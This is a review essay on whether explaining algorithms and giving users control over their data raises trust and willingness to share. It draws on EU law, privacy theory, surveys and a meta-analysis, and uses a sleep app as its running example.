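# Do explanations and user control make people trust algorithms with their data? A review of the evidence

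## The claim that explanation and control create trust

A sleep app is an ordinary example of an algorithm that runs on personal data. A watch records heart rate and movement through the night, and the app turns the recording into a sleep score and advice about bedtimes. At set-up, the app also asks about weight, medication, alcohol and past treatment for depression. Some people fill in every field, others skip the medical questions, and a few give up on the app there. Companies, regulators and researchers often hold that reluctant users would trust the app and share more if the company explained what its algorithm does with their answers and gave them control over those answers.

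Consumer advocates make a similar argument. Müller (2018), in *No Acceptance Without Control*, a policy paper from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, traced public unease about algorithms to their "black-box nature", which prevents the people affected from seeing how a decision is made. The paper names transparency and control as the two factors that can "inspire trust and acceptance in consumers", and says that without transparency and regulation public distrust "is here to stay". By control, Müller meant independent audits of important algorithms and a right to have a human review a decision, rather than user settings. Müller also thought that consumers had good reason for their distrust, since a booking platform may look neutral while it ranks hotels partly by the commission they pay.

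European officials have reasoned similarly. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* traces the idea through EU policy papers from 2018 on. That year, the European Commission called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a "major step for building trust".

### Trust, and whether a system deserves it

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system or organisation because they expect it to act well. A user who tells a sleep app about past depression is vulnerable because that information could reach an insurer or an employer. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, for instance by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that they can rely on the app.

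A system or organisation is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people think of it. A company that sells its users' health answers and writes a friendly privacy page may win a great deal of trust without deserving it. Trust is calibrated when it is high for systems that deserve it and low for those that do not. Policy documents tend to blur these ideas. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 names "trustworthy" AI as a goal in its first recital, but Langenbucher points out that legislators defined neither trust nor trustworthiness in it. This omission matters in practice because a measure that raises everyone's trust in every sleep app helps only if the apps are good.

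Trust also differs from willingness to share, which is what people say they would disclose, and from disclosure, which is what they actually hand over. Privacy concern is a person's stated worry about how others collect and use their data, and a worried person may still complete the form because they want the sleep score. People judge requests for data partly by information-flow norms, which are shared expectations about which data may pass from whom to whom in a given setting. Sending heart-rate readings from the watch to the app, or on to the user's doctor, fits most people's expectations, but sending them to the user's manager does not.

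### Kinds of explanation and kinds of control

"Explaining the algorithm" can mean at least three things. A data-use explanation lists the personal data an algorithm used and where they came from. For a sleep app, these might be last night's pulse from the user's watch and the medication the user entered in March. A system explanation describes how the algorithm works in general, for example that the app compares pulse and movement with recordings from a sleep laboratory to estimate how long each stage of sleep lasted. A decision explanation gives the reasons for a particular person's result, for example that their score fell to 61 because they woke four times and their pulse stayed high until two in the morning.

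A user can have one of these explanations without the others. For example, someone may understand the scoring method well but not know that the company also buys location data. Lawyers often classify explanations by when they are given. In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch Villaronga and colleagues (2019) distinguish prospective transparency, which tells people in advance how a system generally processes data and reaches decisions, from retrospective transparency, which shows how and why it reached a specific decision. System explanations are prospective and decision explanations are retrospective, while a company can explain its data use at either point. None of these explanations amounts to a justification because, as Langenbucher observes, a person may understand how a decision was made and still consider it unfair or unlawful.

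There are also four kinds of control. Control over release is the power to decide whether to give out data at all, such as by leaving the depression question blank. Control over access is the power to decide who can see the data, such as the company alone, a doctor, or the friends with whom the user compares scores. Control over use is the power to decide how the data are used afterwards, such as whether the company may train new models on them or target advertising with them. Control over output is the power to adjust or override what the algorithm recommends or decides, as when a parent of a newborn tells the app to ignore the last three weeks.

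An app can offer plenty of one kind of control and none of another. Settings that let users choose what data to release don't limit what the company does with the data it receives. This gap explains the control paradox, the finding that people who get more control over releasing data may disclose more and end up at greater risk. Müller's audits fit none of the four kinds of control, because a public body or independent auditor exercises that power on users' behalf and most users never exercise it themselves.

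### The chain behind the claim

The claim assumes a sequence of causes:

explanation or control → understanding or felt control → trust → sharing

Any step between explanation and data sharing can fail. Users may skip the explanation or misunderstand it. They may understand it and trust the company less because they learn that their pulse data goes to an advertising firm. They may trust the company completely but leave the medical questions blank because the answers are too tedious to type. Users may also share data without trusting the company at all, for instance when an employer requires the app for a wellness bonus.

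Effects also shrink with each step from explanation to sharing. Suppose that an explanation raises understanding by 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), and that each later step passes on 0.4 of the change before it. In a simple linear model, the effect on sharing is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064 standard deviations, unless explanation also affects sharing by some other route.

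Most studies can be useful without covering the whole sequence, but it matters which part they cover. A survey that finds more trusting people more willing to share is evidence only about the last step, from trust to sharing, and it measures intentions rather than behavior. An experiment that shows people an explanation and then asks how far they trust the app does not measure the steps in between or whether they then share data, so even a strong result is no evidence that anyone would share more data.

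The causal order is also open to doubt. Felzmann and colleagues argue that how much people value an explanation depends partly on whether they judge the provider trustworthy. If they are right, some trust has to come first, since a user who suspects the sleep company of lying is unlikely to believe its explanation.

### Three readings of "precondition"

Advocates often say that trust requires explanation. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* quotes the legal scholar Georgios Pavlidis, who calls explainability "a prerequisite for accountability, fairness, public trust" and effective supervision. "Prerequisite" and "precondition" can have three meanings here, and the same finding may refute one but not affect another.

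On the first reading, people cannot trust a system without explanation or control. A few clear cases of people trusting a system that they cannot control and that nobody has explained to them would refute this claim, taken strictly. Langenbucher, who argues that explainability is a core component of trust-based regulation but not a necessary one, points out that people who use AI to design a birthday card do not care how it produced the picture, as long as they like it. An advocate could limit the claim to serious matters such as credit or health, where Langenbucher agrees that people are likely to want reasons. Testing this narrower claim requires a comparison group that receives no explanation of a serious decision. If that group still reports substantial trust, the narrower claim fails too. However, people in the group may rely on their knowledge that regulators exist, so the experiment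 would not refute Müller's point about oversight.

The second reading is that explanation or control is sufficient to create trust. This would be false if people received a clear explanation, understood it and remained distrustful. Their distrust could be reasonable, for example if they learned from the explanation that the sleep company sells medication data.

The third, more modest reading is that explanation or control raises trust on average, as one influence among others. Individual counterexamples do not refute this. That would take well-run experiments in which average trust stays the same or falls when people receive an explanation, with enough participants to detect a small rise. Even then, the average could hide opposite reactions, with one group reassured and another alarmed. Most of the empirical research bears on this reading, although slogans about trust usually rely on the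 first two.

Readers need three statistical ideas to follow that research. The correlation r runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. An r of 0.3 between trust and willingness to share means that differences in one account for about 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences in the other. It does not show whether trust leads to sharing, sharing leads to trust, or an easy-going temperament leads to both. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If people who saw an explanation average 4.6 on a seven-point trust scale, people who saw none average 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

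Random assignment means that chance decides who sees the explanation. When users decide for themselves whether to open the app's "How we use your data" page, those who open it are probably more curious or more suspicious than the rest, which may account for any difference in trust. Random assignment ensures that the groups differ beforehand only by chance, so a difference in trust too large to be chance is good evidence that the explanation caused it.

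### What European law already requires

In the EU, much of what the claim recommends is already a legal duty.

| Provision | What people can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of how an organisation processes their data, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions | Applicable since 2018; reform under negotiation |
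| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, a copy of their data and the same information about automated decisions | As above |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions | As above |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | A plain statement of the main parameters of an online platform's recommender system, and of any options for changing them | Applicable to platforms generally since February 2024 |
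| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | On very large platforms and search engines, at least one version of each recommender system that does without profiling | Applicable to the first such services since August 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them | Tied to high-risk rules, most of which start in December 2027 or later |

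For the sleep app, Articles 13 to 15 matter most. Article 22 would not ordinarily apply, because a sleep score on its own has no legal effect. It could apply if an insurer let software set premiums from the score with no person involved. Article 22 permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Health data carry further restrictions. The Digital Services Act would apply elsewhere, for example when a video platform recommends films about insomnia to the same user.

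For years lawyers disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it disclosed suggested she had very good credit, although the actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy.

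On 27 February 2025 the judges held that Article 15 gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU suggested that a company might tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The ruling therefore covers both data-use and decision explanations. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed material to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

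The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would adjust the rules on transparency and access and parts of Article 22, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys. National governments have resisted some of the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Three-way negotiations will follow, and the existing articles stand until those finish.

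*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and, among other changes, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and 2 December 2027 for the rules on high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring. None of its milestones mentions Article 86. That article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it may formally apply already, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules have not yet taken effect. Langenbucher expects Article 86 mostly to fill gaps that GDPR Article 15 leaves.

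These rights would have a purpose even if they did nothing for trust. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the right to information about automated decisions exists mainly so that people can express their view of a decision and contest it. Field studies can test whether people share more data under the GDPR, but they can't settle whether a refused customer should learn the reason. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used access requests under the same law to defend their rights at work. The drivers and the Austrian customer did not have to trust the companies for the right to be useful. The customer would even have good reason to trust Dun & Bradstreet less if an explanation exposed a mismatch between what the company told her and how it had scored her.

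## Why explanation and control might raise trust or lower it

Unlike the refused customer, someone whom Dun & Bradstreet had scored correctly might have trusted the company more after reading an honest explanation. Theories of trust differ on which reaction to expect and when, so they predict different experimental results.

The simplest reason explanation might raise trust is that it reduces uncertainty. People who do not know where a sleep app sends their pulse readings may assume the worst, and if they are told clearly, they no longer have to guess. If explanation works this way, it should raise trust most among people who knew least beforehand, and vague reassurance should have little effect.

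Explanation may also signal good faith. A company that describes its data use in detail gives journalists and regulators something to check, which is riskier for a company that secretly sells medication records than for an honest one. Users can therefore find the explanation reassuring without reading it. The signal is weaker under the GDPR, which requires honest and dishonest companies alike to publish a privacy notice, so honest companies can distinguish themselves only by being unusually open.

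A third reason explanations might raise trust is that they help people judge whether a procedure was fair, and people often accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think it was. Explanations should then raise trust most among people the algorithm has turned down, since successful loan applicants, for example, seldom ask how the lender decided. Explaining at set-up how data will be used should have less effect, because no decision has been made yet.

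An explanation could lower trust simply by bringing a risk to mind. A user who reads that no insurer will see their answer about depression may start thinking about insurers. In that case, explaining even harmless practices should lower trust, perhaps only until people stop thinking about the risk. An explanation could also lower trust by revealing a practice that people reject. That loss should last longer and occur only when the practice is objectionable. *Trustworthy Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2021), which proposes software that shows people how others use their data, notes that excessive detail, poor framing and technical language can also reduce trust.

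Control could raise or lower trust for similar reasons. A delete button lets users limit the damage if they have misjudged the company, and offering one suggests that the company expects users to stay by choice. However, a long menu of permissions could lower trust by showing users how many parties might want their data.

Explanation and control may also leave trust unchanged, because people do not read the explanation or cannot act on it. Zieglmeier and Pretschner cite the 2020 version of Google's privacy policy, which ran to 30 pages. Shorter notices are the usual remedy, but Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that people do not read full notices and that short ones leave out the details that matter, such as who the company's business partners are and what they have promised to do. She calls this the "transparency paradox".

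Patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand. Nissenbaum thinks they can do so because they trust the system around the form, including doctors' long training, state certification and professional codes. If she is right, an explanation from a hospital's sleep clinic should raise trust more than the same explanation from an unknown app.

### Benefits, risks and norms

Much research on disclosure starts from the privacy calculus, a model in which people weigh the expected benefits of giving out data against the expected risks. In its simplest form, a person shares if

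B > p × L

where B is the benefit, p is the chance of misuse as the person sees it, and L is the loss they would suffer. Suppose that a user values better bedtime advice at €6, puts the chance that the app leaks their history of depression at 2 per cent, and would count a leak as a €400 loss. The expected loss is €8, so they leave the question blank. If they then learn that the answer never leaves their phone and lower their estimate to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to €4 and they answer.

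An explanation can also change B. A user who learns that the answer greatly improves the advice might share the answer without trusting the company any more than before. Someone who values the advice at €50 would have answered without an explanation, so in this model explanation changes sharing mainly among people who are close to undecided. Control has a similar effect if it lowers the risk that people perceive, whether or not it lowers the real risk. Users could then end up worse off because of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels protected.

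Nissenbaum doubts two assumptions behind the idea that people trade personal data for services. People may not be choosing freely if refusing would hurt them socially or financially. They also can't estimate the risk, because the arrangements keep changing and, she guesses, only a handful of experts could work out where online advertising sends data.

Her alternative is contextual integrity, the theory from which the idea of information-flow norms comes. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where other definitions equate privacy with secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five features:

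- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality

A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow of information into a privacy violation. Patients accept that a doctor may discuss their case with a specialist, but would be dismayed if the doctor sold the same facts to a marketing company.

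On this view, people do not always give up privacy when they give up information. Tenants show landlords their finances and taxpayers report their earnings, and Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in either case because both flows are appropriate. The privacy calculus and contextual integrity therefore differ on how users will react when they learn from an explanation that the sleep app sells pulse data. According to the calculus, users should tolerate the sale if the discount is large enough. According to contextual integrity, many will still be angry, because a discount doesn't make the buyer an appropriate recipient. Some researchers have tested contextual integrity by changing one feature of an information flow at a time.

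Inference is a harder problem for the theory. Nissenbaum points out that people have no norms about mouse clicks or bare location coordinates because these seem to mean nothing on their own, yet companies can derive meaningful facts from them. A user may not mind that an app records movement in bed but may strongly object if it infers a pregnancy from that movement. A data-use explanation that lists only "movement" would reassure this user only because it omits the inference.

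### What honest explanation does to average trust

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) call trust a "Bayesian attitude", meaning that it should change as evidence comes in. Taken literally, this gives little reason to expect explanations to raise trust in every case.

Imagine 100 services, half of which misuse personal data. Users know this but can't tell which ones do, so they give each service a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Every service then publishes an honest explanation. These explanations correctly indicate whether a service is safe 80 per cent of the time.

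| | Reassuring explanation | Alarming explanation | All services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe services | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Services that misuse data | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Belief that a service is safe, after reading | 80% | 20% | 50% on average |

Of the 50 services with reassuring explanations, 40 are safe, so users' belief that any one of these 50 is safe rises to 80 per cent. For the other 50 it falls to 20 per cent, and the average is still 50 per cent. A more accurate explanation would push the two groups further apart without changing the average, because if people could expect evidence to raise their belief, they should have raised it already. For users who update correctly, honest explanations therefore help distinguish safe services from unsafe ones but do not raise average trust.

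Sharing can still change a great deal. If users share only with services they think are at least 60 per cent likely to be safe, they share with none before the explanations and with 50 afterwards. If 40 per cent is enough for them, they share with all 100 before and only 50 afterwards. In both cases, 40 of the 50 services that end up with data are safe. Average belief does not change in either case, so a researcher who measured only that would miss the effect on sharing.

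The result depends on users starting with the right proportion. If they begin too suspicious, giving each service a 30 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the same explanations raise average belief to about 36 per cent. If they begin too trusting, at 70 per cent, average belief falls to about 64 per cent. Advocates who expect explanations to raise trust may believe that the public underrates most companies, an empirical claim that will be true of only some industries.

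Another way out is for services to improve because they have to disclose. If 20 of the 50 offenders stop misusing data, and users know it, average belief rises to 70 per cent, and the rise is justified. Zieglmeier and Pretschner hope for a similar effect from software that would record each use of a person's data in a tamper-proof log and show that person the entries. An employee who found a misuse could take the log to a works council or a lawyer, and colleagues who knew this might not misuse the data at all. The deterrent is "felt accountability", the sense that one may have to answer for what one does. Members of their three-month focus group found the transparency beneficial, but that is not evidence that misuse would fall. Zieglmeier and Pretschner acknowledge that highly sensitive data such as health records still need restrictions in advance, and that employees need protection if they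 are to act on what they find.

Users may also dislike uncertainty itself. Suppose that people rate their trust at 3 out of 7 when they think a service is 50 per cent likely to be safe, at 6 when they think it is 80 per cent likely, and at 2 when they think it is 20 per cent likely. If explanations shift half of the 50 per cent beliefs to 80 per cent and half to 20 per cent, the average rating rises from 3 to 4, although the average belief stays the same. These users benefit because they no longer have to deal with services they know nothing about.

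The worst possibility is that users misread the explanation. If they mistake half of the alarming explanations for reassuring ones, their belief that a service is safe will be 80 per cent for 75 services, but only 45 of those are safe. Their average belief rises to 65 per cent, which a company could present as a success, although users now trust 30 services that misuse their data.

### Whether more trust is the right aim

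In the BBC's Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the supposed link between openness and trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever while people reported trusting them less. She thought reformers should have targeted deception, which damages trust, rather than secrecy, which often does not. Families and friends, for example, trust one another without full disclosure. She argued that publication can even encourage deception, because people may "massage the truth" when they know the public will read their words. Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, later took up this argument.

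The historical part of this argument is the weakest part. Trust might have fallen further without the publications, and O'Neill herself doubts that it fell at all. She notes that people who claim to distrust institutions still drink tap water when they could buy bottled water, and still want operations from the hospital consultants they say they distrust. She adds that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust.

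O'Neill's point about checking is stronger. People place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and test it, and a lot of information they can't test may only add to their uncertainty. Consent forms don't avoid the problem, because they also depend on some prior trust. A sleep company's promise never to sell data is therefore worth little until somebody can verify it. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the aim of more trust "misconceived". She thinks people should trust those who deserve it, so an institution's first task is to be trustworthy. By that standard, the explanations from the 100 services succeed even though average trust doesn't change.

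*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust as reliance without monitoring. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic system acts on its output with little or no checking. Some doctors do this without having judged how good the system is, perhaps for lack of time, while others think it reliable and check it anyway. In what the paper calls paradigmatic trust, the doctor both believes the system is trustworthy and relies on it without monitoring. On this account, explanation fosters justified paradigmatic trust only if it gives the doctor good grounds for that belief and the doctor checks less as a result.

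Ferrario and Loi doubt that an explanation gives users more reason to think a system is reliable or lets them monitor it less. Testers can measure reliability without knowing how the system works, and studying an explanation is itself a form of monitoring. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system that classifies skin lesions and is, on average, more accurate than doctors of similar experience. A tool highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the system. These are far from the lesion, so the doctor overrules the system. The explanation helped because the doctor was not relying on the system blindly. However, it gives the patient a better reason to trust the doctor and the system as a pair. Ferrario and Loi accept the odd consequence that the public can trust medical AI partly because doctors do not trust it fully.

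They argue that explanation can raise later trust only if it has helped developers improve the system and independent tests confirm the improvement. This argument suits diagnosis better than data use. A hospital can test a classifier on thousands of known cases, but a sleep app's users have no comparable record of what the company did with other people's medication lists. An account of data use that an outsider has verified may be the best evidence available to them.

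Kim and Routledge start from O'Neill's work on medical consent and reach a more favorable view of explanation. They argue that a company can't tell people who accept its terms everything a learning algorithm will later do with their data, because it doesn't know. Their consent is therefore incomplete, and they have to trust the company for the rest. That trust is reasonable only if the company shows that it will answer for its conduct, and being ready to explain itself afterwards is evidence that it will.

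Two moral rights follow. One is the right to a remedial explanation, which belongs to people whom a company has harmed or wronged. Kim and Routledge give the example of Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019 and received a twentieth of her husband's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A company representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said that it did not consider gender. Hansson could not learn from either answer what had gone wrong, if anything had, or who should correct it. For a simple scoring formula, Kim and Routledge suggest multiplying the weight of each factor by the applicant's own value and reporting the largest results. An applicant might learn that the formula gave only moderate weight to the length of a credit history, but that hers was short enough to matter a great deal.

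The other right is to an updating explanation, and it belongs to everyone whose data a company uses, whether or not they have been harmed. A patient who agreed to an operation may later want to stop researchers from using the removed tissue, and so needs to know that they plan to use it. Users likewise need to know about later uses of their data to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

This defence is based on trust, but it doesn't claim that explanations will increase trust. Kim and Routledge concede that explanation can't repair a business model built on surveillance and manipulation, though users who understood the model could at least lower their trust. They treat the right to an explanation as a moral one, which holds whether or not it is good for business. Their argument still needs a penalty for false explanations, which they say little about. Without one, a dishonest company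 can promise explanations as easily as an honest one, so the promise is no evidence of honesty.

### What control asks of users

Users who can change what an algorithm does have less need to take the company's word for how it behaves. But König (2022) argues in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* that controlling an algorithm's output is harder work than it sounds. One of his examples is an assistant that scans email for meeting requests. It will miss some requests and flag some messages that are not requests, and a setting that reduces one error increases the other. The user has to decide, even if only by keeping the default, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed meeting. The choices for a news feed are vaguer, such as how much weight to give diversity of content relative to popularity.

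Users therefore need to understand what each setting does and know their own values precisely enough to express them as numbers. König describes a study in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food among charities. They had to say, for instance, whether a district's poverty should count twice as much as travel time, and some realised that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently. König accepts that such self-scrutiny can be useful, but users must learn to describe themselves in a form that a computer can process. Where the provider makes money from profiles, their settings become one more source of personal data.

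If König is right, control over output should mostly benefit people with the skill and patience to use it. Others may only feel in control. Research that König cites suggests that even placebo controls, which have no effect on the algorithm, may increase satisfaction, so satisfied users are not proof that a setting works. His argument is conceptual and applies less to control over the release of data. People can leave a question about depression blank without understanding algorithms, but they need some understanding to know how much privacy this gives them, since the app may be able to infer low mood from months of sleep records they have already shared.

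## What surveys and meta-analyses show

Controls may demand a lot of users, but most people who answer opinion surveys say they want more control and more information. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults about AI in medicine. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that 72 per cent thought it extremely or very important for doctors to tell them about any use of AI in their care. About 80 per cent wanted to know if AI analysed a scan, made a diagnosis or explained a lab result, and 56 per cent wanted to know if it scheduled the appointment. Such disclosure is less than an explanation, since a patient who is told that AI read their scan may still not know why it flagged a shadow on the lung.

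Of the same people, 53 per cent said they had little or no say in whether a provider uses AI in their care. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say, and only 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had.

*YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026) reported a poll in France, Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and Poland. In each country, between 73 and 87 per cent of people opposed technology companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later. Between 52 and 72 per cent did not trust companies such as Meta and OpenAI to protect their data while developing AI. The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll and published it in December 2026 as part of its opposition to the Digital Omnibus, so the choice of questions calls for some caution.

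None of this shows that notice or control would make anyone more trusting. Saying yes to a pollster is easier than reading a notice, so people who want one may not read it. They may also want the information so that they can refuse. A patient who suspects that diagnostic software is unreliable has good reason to ask for notice, and a hospital that provides it may lose the patient's consent without gaining any trust.

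The wish for control is not simply a sign of distrust. In every country in the YouGov poll, at least 73 per cent of people wanted companies to ask permission, while at most 72 per cent said they distrusted them. At least a few people in each country therefore wanted to be asked but did not say they distrusted companies.

The use of AI chatbots is growing even though most US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. They found that 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. By June the figure was 51 per cent (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the February survey, 71 per cent expected the spread of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3 per cent expected it to become more secure.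 Since 49 and 71 add up to 120, at least 20 per cent of adults must both use chatbots and expect AI to make their information less secure.

Some of this use is sensitive, since a fifth of adults went to chatbots for medical advice, which often means describing symptoms, and a tenth for emotional support. O'Neill warned that behaviour is weak evidence of trust when people have no alternative, but half of American adults don't use a chatbot, so most users probably have a choice. Some of the 38 per cent of employed adults who use chatbots for work may not. People may also expect AI in general to weaken security without distrusting the chatbot they use. Even so, the survey is evidence against the idea that people must feel reassured about their data before they will use such a service.

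### How closely explainability and trust go together

Many smaller studies measure whether people trust systems more when they find them easier to understand, which surveys of what people want do not. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pools the statistical results of such studies. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer-science papers from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The search would have missed papers that used only "transparency" instead of "explainability". The three databases returned a combined 1,305 records, which may include duplicates, and Atf and Lewis kept 90 studies.

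Their main result is a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. It comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study. A fixed-effects model, which assumes one true correlation for all 90, gave nearly the same answer. The paper gives the random-effects result twice, with different figures:

| Result in Atf and Lewis | Correlation (r) | 95% interval | Z-value |
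|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 0.204 | 0.194 to 0.214 | 38.842 |
| Random effects, in the table of results | 0.196 | 0.174 to 0.218 | 17.126 |
| Random effects, in the discussion of the results | 0.194 | 0.174 to 0.210 | 7.68 |

The Z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, so it should match the width of the interval. The value of 17.126 does, but 7.68 would imply a much wider interval, roughly 0.15 to 0.24, and is probably a mistake. Either value would rule out chance as the explanation for the correlation.

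An r of 0.196 means that differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust. If researchers split people into two equal groups by how explainable they find a system, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of those who find it more explainable will have above-average trust, compared with 44 per cent of those who find it less so. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. On the scale they adopt, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak.

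The average also conceals a good deal of variation. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 per cent, which means that about four-fifths of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them, with chance accounting for the rest. How far the true correlations spread depends on another figure, tau², their estimated variance. They report 0.009, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.095. A rough 95 per cent range for the true correlation in a new study is therefore

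0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.01 to 0.38

So someone who studies a new system could find almost no relationship between explainability and trust, or one about twice as strong as the average. This range is much wider than the interval of 0.174 to 0.218, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. The paper does not state whether tau² refers to plain correlations or to a transformed scale that meta-analysts often use. The transformed scale would lower the top of the range only to about 0.37.

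A more serious doubt concerns the data behind the average. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those studies may have reported some numbers, but the paper does not explain how they derived a correlation with trust from interviews. If a third of the data rests on an undocumented conversion, the average is not reliable to three decimal places.

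The pooled studies also mix explanations with different purposes. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected facts to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their analysis includes both. Flattering explanations of bad systems can therefore contribute to the positive correlation, as well as honest explanations of good ones, so the correlation doesn't show that trust was better calibrated.

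Most importantly, the paper is about confidence in AI generally. It defines trust as confidence that a model will perform correctly and predictably, and only 17 of the 90 studies focused on data governance and ethics. Someone who uses a sleep app may be certain that its score is accurate and just as certain that the company sells the recordings. Better explanations of the score might increase their confidence in its accuracy without changing their belief about the recordings.

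One case that Atf and Lewis describe suggests why the average is low. In Vienna, the researchers Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a platform that showed people their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of the platform's data sources, calculations and limits, but the account hardly changed their experience or their intention to use the platform. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit. One local project can't show how common this is, but it fits Nissenbaum's view that people rely more on the institutions behind a consent form than on its text.

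### What a single questionnaire cannot separate

Most studies in Atf and Lewis measured trust by questionnaire. If participants also use the same questionnaire to rate how well a system explains itself, the two sets of answers may be correlated for reasons unrelated to explanation.

Shared-method bias occurs when two measures are correlated partly because researchers collected them in the same way. Suppose users of the sleep app rate the statements "The app explains itself clearly" and "I trust the app" from 1 to 7. Some people tend to agree with any statement, while others rarely do. If this tendency accounts for a fifth of the variation in the answers to each statement, it produces a correlation of 0.2 on its own, even if users' real opinions of the explanation are unrelated to their trust.

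The correlation in this example is as large as the one Atf and Lewis found. This does not show that their result is an artefact, since random assignment would rule out this bias in any experiments they pooled. But the pooled figure does not separate experiments from surveys, so we cannot tell how large the correlation would be without the surveys.

Even if nobody in the sleep app survey has this habit, trust may have come first, as Felzmann and colleagues suggest. Users who already trusted the app may have rated its explanation as clear, while suspicious users called the same text evasive. This is reverse causation. A survey of 50,000 users would estimate the correlation more precisely but would still not show which opinion came first.

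### Control and privacy concern

Researchers studying control have more often examined privacy concern than trust. The largest recent synthesis, *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026), uses data from 305 empirical papers covering three decades. It identifies 24 antecedents, or proposed causes, of privacy concern and 7 consequences. Another 6 factors have been treated as both causes and consequences, which suggests that the causal order is unsettled.

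In a summary for practitioners, Luu and Harrison report that perceived control and assurance mechanisms are more strongly related to privacy concern than age, gender or personality. Assurance mechanisms, such as privacy seals or guarantees, tell users their data are safe. How sensitive the information was and how vulnerable people felt also mattered more than demographic traits. Luu and Harrison conclude that companies and regulators will do better by increasing control and transparency than by tailoring their approach to types of people.

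This comparison is useful because a company can redesign its settings but can't change its users' ages. It is weaker support for the claim that control creates trust, because age and gender may predict concern so poorly that outperforming them is easy. Perceived control is also a feeling, and settings may produce it without giving users any real power, as the placebo controls König discusses did.

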